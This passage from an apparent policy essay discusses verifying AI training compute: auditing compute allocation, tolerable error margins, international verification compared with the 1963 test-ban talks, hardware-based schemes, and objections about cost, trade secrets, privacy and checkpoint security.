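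A third-party auditor would verify each report. Dean and Larsen propose that companies initially publish the reports in the safety frameworks they produce under SB 53, then move them as soon as possible to financial disclosures or another channel with real legal liability. They expect the move to make executives check their figures more carefully, though they acknowledge that executives could still lie or that staff could deceive them. Lifland considers publication desirable but less important than verification.

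### Would a 6% error be small enough?

Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method could reliably verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong reason to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even then. That figure is a projection, not a result from real audits.

How useful that would be depends on the rule the auditor is checking. If the figure means six percentage points of a company's total compute, it is small compared with the change in Dean and Larsen's example, where pacing cuts capabilities research from 66% to 20%. But Lifland also gives the example of a 10% cap on compute for AI research, and a company that reported exactly 10% could then be using 16%.

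An earlier proposal, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, would leave even less room for error. It suggests reserving at least 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety research whose results the company publishes. The remaining 5%, for capabilities research, is less than the possible error.

A 6% error would also be large enough to hide a training run. On a cluster of 100,000 H100s, it would be about 53 million GPU-hours a year, more than ten times what an efficient run of 10²⁵ FLOP would need. The disclosures could therefore show how a company divides its compute, but not whether it trained another model above the EU threshold.

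### When the auditor is a rival state

A national regulator can fine a company for false reports and protect employees who expose them. A state checking a rival has much less power over the people who keep the records, and it may suspect that the rival government is helping its companies hide something.

War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* compares the problem with the nuclear test-ban talks of 1963. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year, while the United States asked for seven. Seismologists couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and inspections that might settle the question could also be used for spying. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

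An auditor faces a similar problem when a replay fails and the cause could be either a faulty chip or a false record. More access might show which it was, but it could also reveal how the other side trains its models. The article points out that each government had to decide how much uncertainty it could accept, so neither three nor seven was a technical answer. Parties to an AI agreement would similarly have to decide how many unexplained mismatches to allow.

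The article's main example is an agreement between the United States and China to declare and monitor every training run above a certain size. Such an agreement would give each side warning of the other's progress without limiting that progress. A small error in a run's compute figure would matter mainly near the threshold, but failing to declare a run above the threshold would be a violation even if the run's records were perfect.

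Two reports differ on how soon states could verify such agreements. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) considers verifying the amount and allocation of compute possible now or in the near future. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the University of Oxford, estimates that states could verify rules on AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme it describes would require special verification hardware in the data centres and a separate data centre that both sides had checked and could use for confidential computations.

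The reports may differ because an auditor would have to prove different things under each. Counting chips and estimating their use takes less new technology than proving what the chips computed. Baker and colleagues found that the methods needed for that proof are often still unbuilt or untested.

Some of that work has begun. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports that two organizations, Ulyssean and Amodo, built prototype network taps in 2025 and 2026. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) describes a method for proving that a cluster ran no undeclared workloads. The auditor would check that the operator couldn't have tampered with the evidence and that the operator's claims matched it. The method doesn't determine whether the declared work was allowed.

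*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system meant to work without either side having to trust the other's chips. Powerful machines would rerun samples of the work, while much simpler devices, which are easier to inspect for hidden functions, would do the hashing and comparisons and control what information left the site. But an earlier draft of the design, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, leaves out secret data centres, which its author considers a more political than technical problem. Without a reliable inventory of chips, even perfect records from the declared sites couldn't establish a country's total compute.

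### The case for stricter records

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that training compute is among the subjects AI companies disclose least about, so outsiders currently have little to check. The companies' average transparency score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though part of the fall may reflect new questions and newly included companies.

In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined 61 public claims by 12 AI developers about performance, safety and reliability. Outsiders could directly verify only 21% of the claims using the information released with them. This figure isn't specific to compute, but it suggests that developers often publish numbers without giving readers a way to test them.

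Common rules would also make figures easier to compare. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that compute audits are difficult without shared standards like those that companies and banks follow in financial accounting. Casper, Bailey and Schreier warn in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that unclear counting rules create loopholes in laws based on compute thresholds.

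Stricter records would also help honest trainers explain a failed replay.

### Objections and replies

Storage is a fairly small part of the cost of making training replayable. Ten pairs of full checkpoints for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would take up about 113 TB, which is modest for a company running thousands of GPUs. Making the arithmetic repeatable can cost far more because it can slow computation. The slowdown ranges from almost none in ByteDance's system to fivefold for OPEN-1B, which was designed to give identical results on different hardware. A law could therefore require detailed logs and a few checkpoints without requiring exact replay on any machine.

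Critics may also worry that developers would bear these costs for a risk that never materializes, or that the rules would favour a few large companies. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues share both concerns and are unsure whether slowing AI development would do more good than harm. They still recommend transparency and verification measures because they think some would be worthwhile even if the risks turned out to be small.

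Counting rules could also discourage safety work if the compute it used pushed a model over a threshold. Casper and colleagues want accounting standards to avoid this. The Commission already exempts one kind of safety work, model evaluations.

Training records can reveal trade secrets, such as a model's architecture, data and methods, which a competitor could copy. Limiting who sees the records is one way to protect them. Under the EU code, regulators receive the information meant for them only on request, and the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* limits each request to what is strictly necessary. The AI Futures Project would let companies remove details such as model architecture from the safety research they publish, but auditors would still get the full records.

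That may satisfy a company dealing with its own government, but probably not a state dealing with a rival. Peigné and colleagues hope to solve this with zero-knowledge proofs that would confirm training stayed within a compute limit without revealing the model's architecture, though their method is still a research plan.

**User privacy.** Dean and Larsen's database would link customers' accounts to their use of a model and sometimes include transcripts. It would omit transcripts for customers whose agreements prevent the company from keeping them, which protects those customers but makes it harder for an auditor to confirm what the compute was for. The published report would show only how the company allocated its compute and descriptions of sampled projects. Replaying training also raises a privacy problem, because training data may contain personal information. Running the replay on isolated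 machines would let the auditor check the result without taking the data away.

**Security of stored weights.** Every extra checkpoint is a file that a thief could steal, and a full one contains everything needed to continue training. The trainer can reduce the risk by keeping the checkpoints itself, giving the auditor only their hashes until the auditor selects a segment to replay, and then deleting the checkpoints the auditor no longer needs. For models above the 10²⁵ threshold, the AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity throughout the model's life. The Commission counts that life from the start of the main training run, so the duty should cover checkpoints saved during training.
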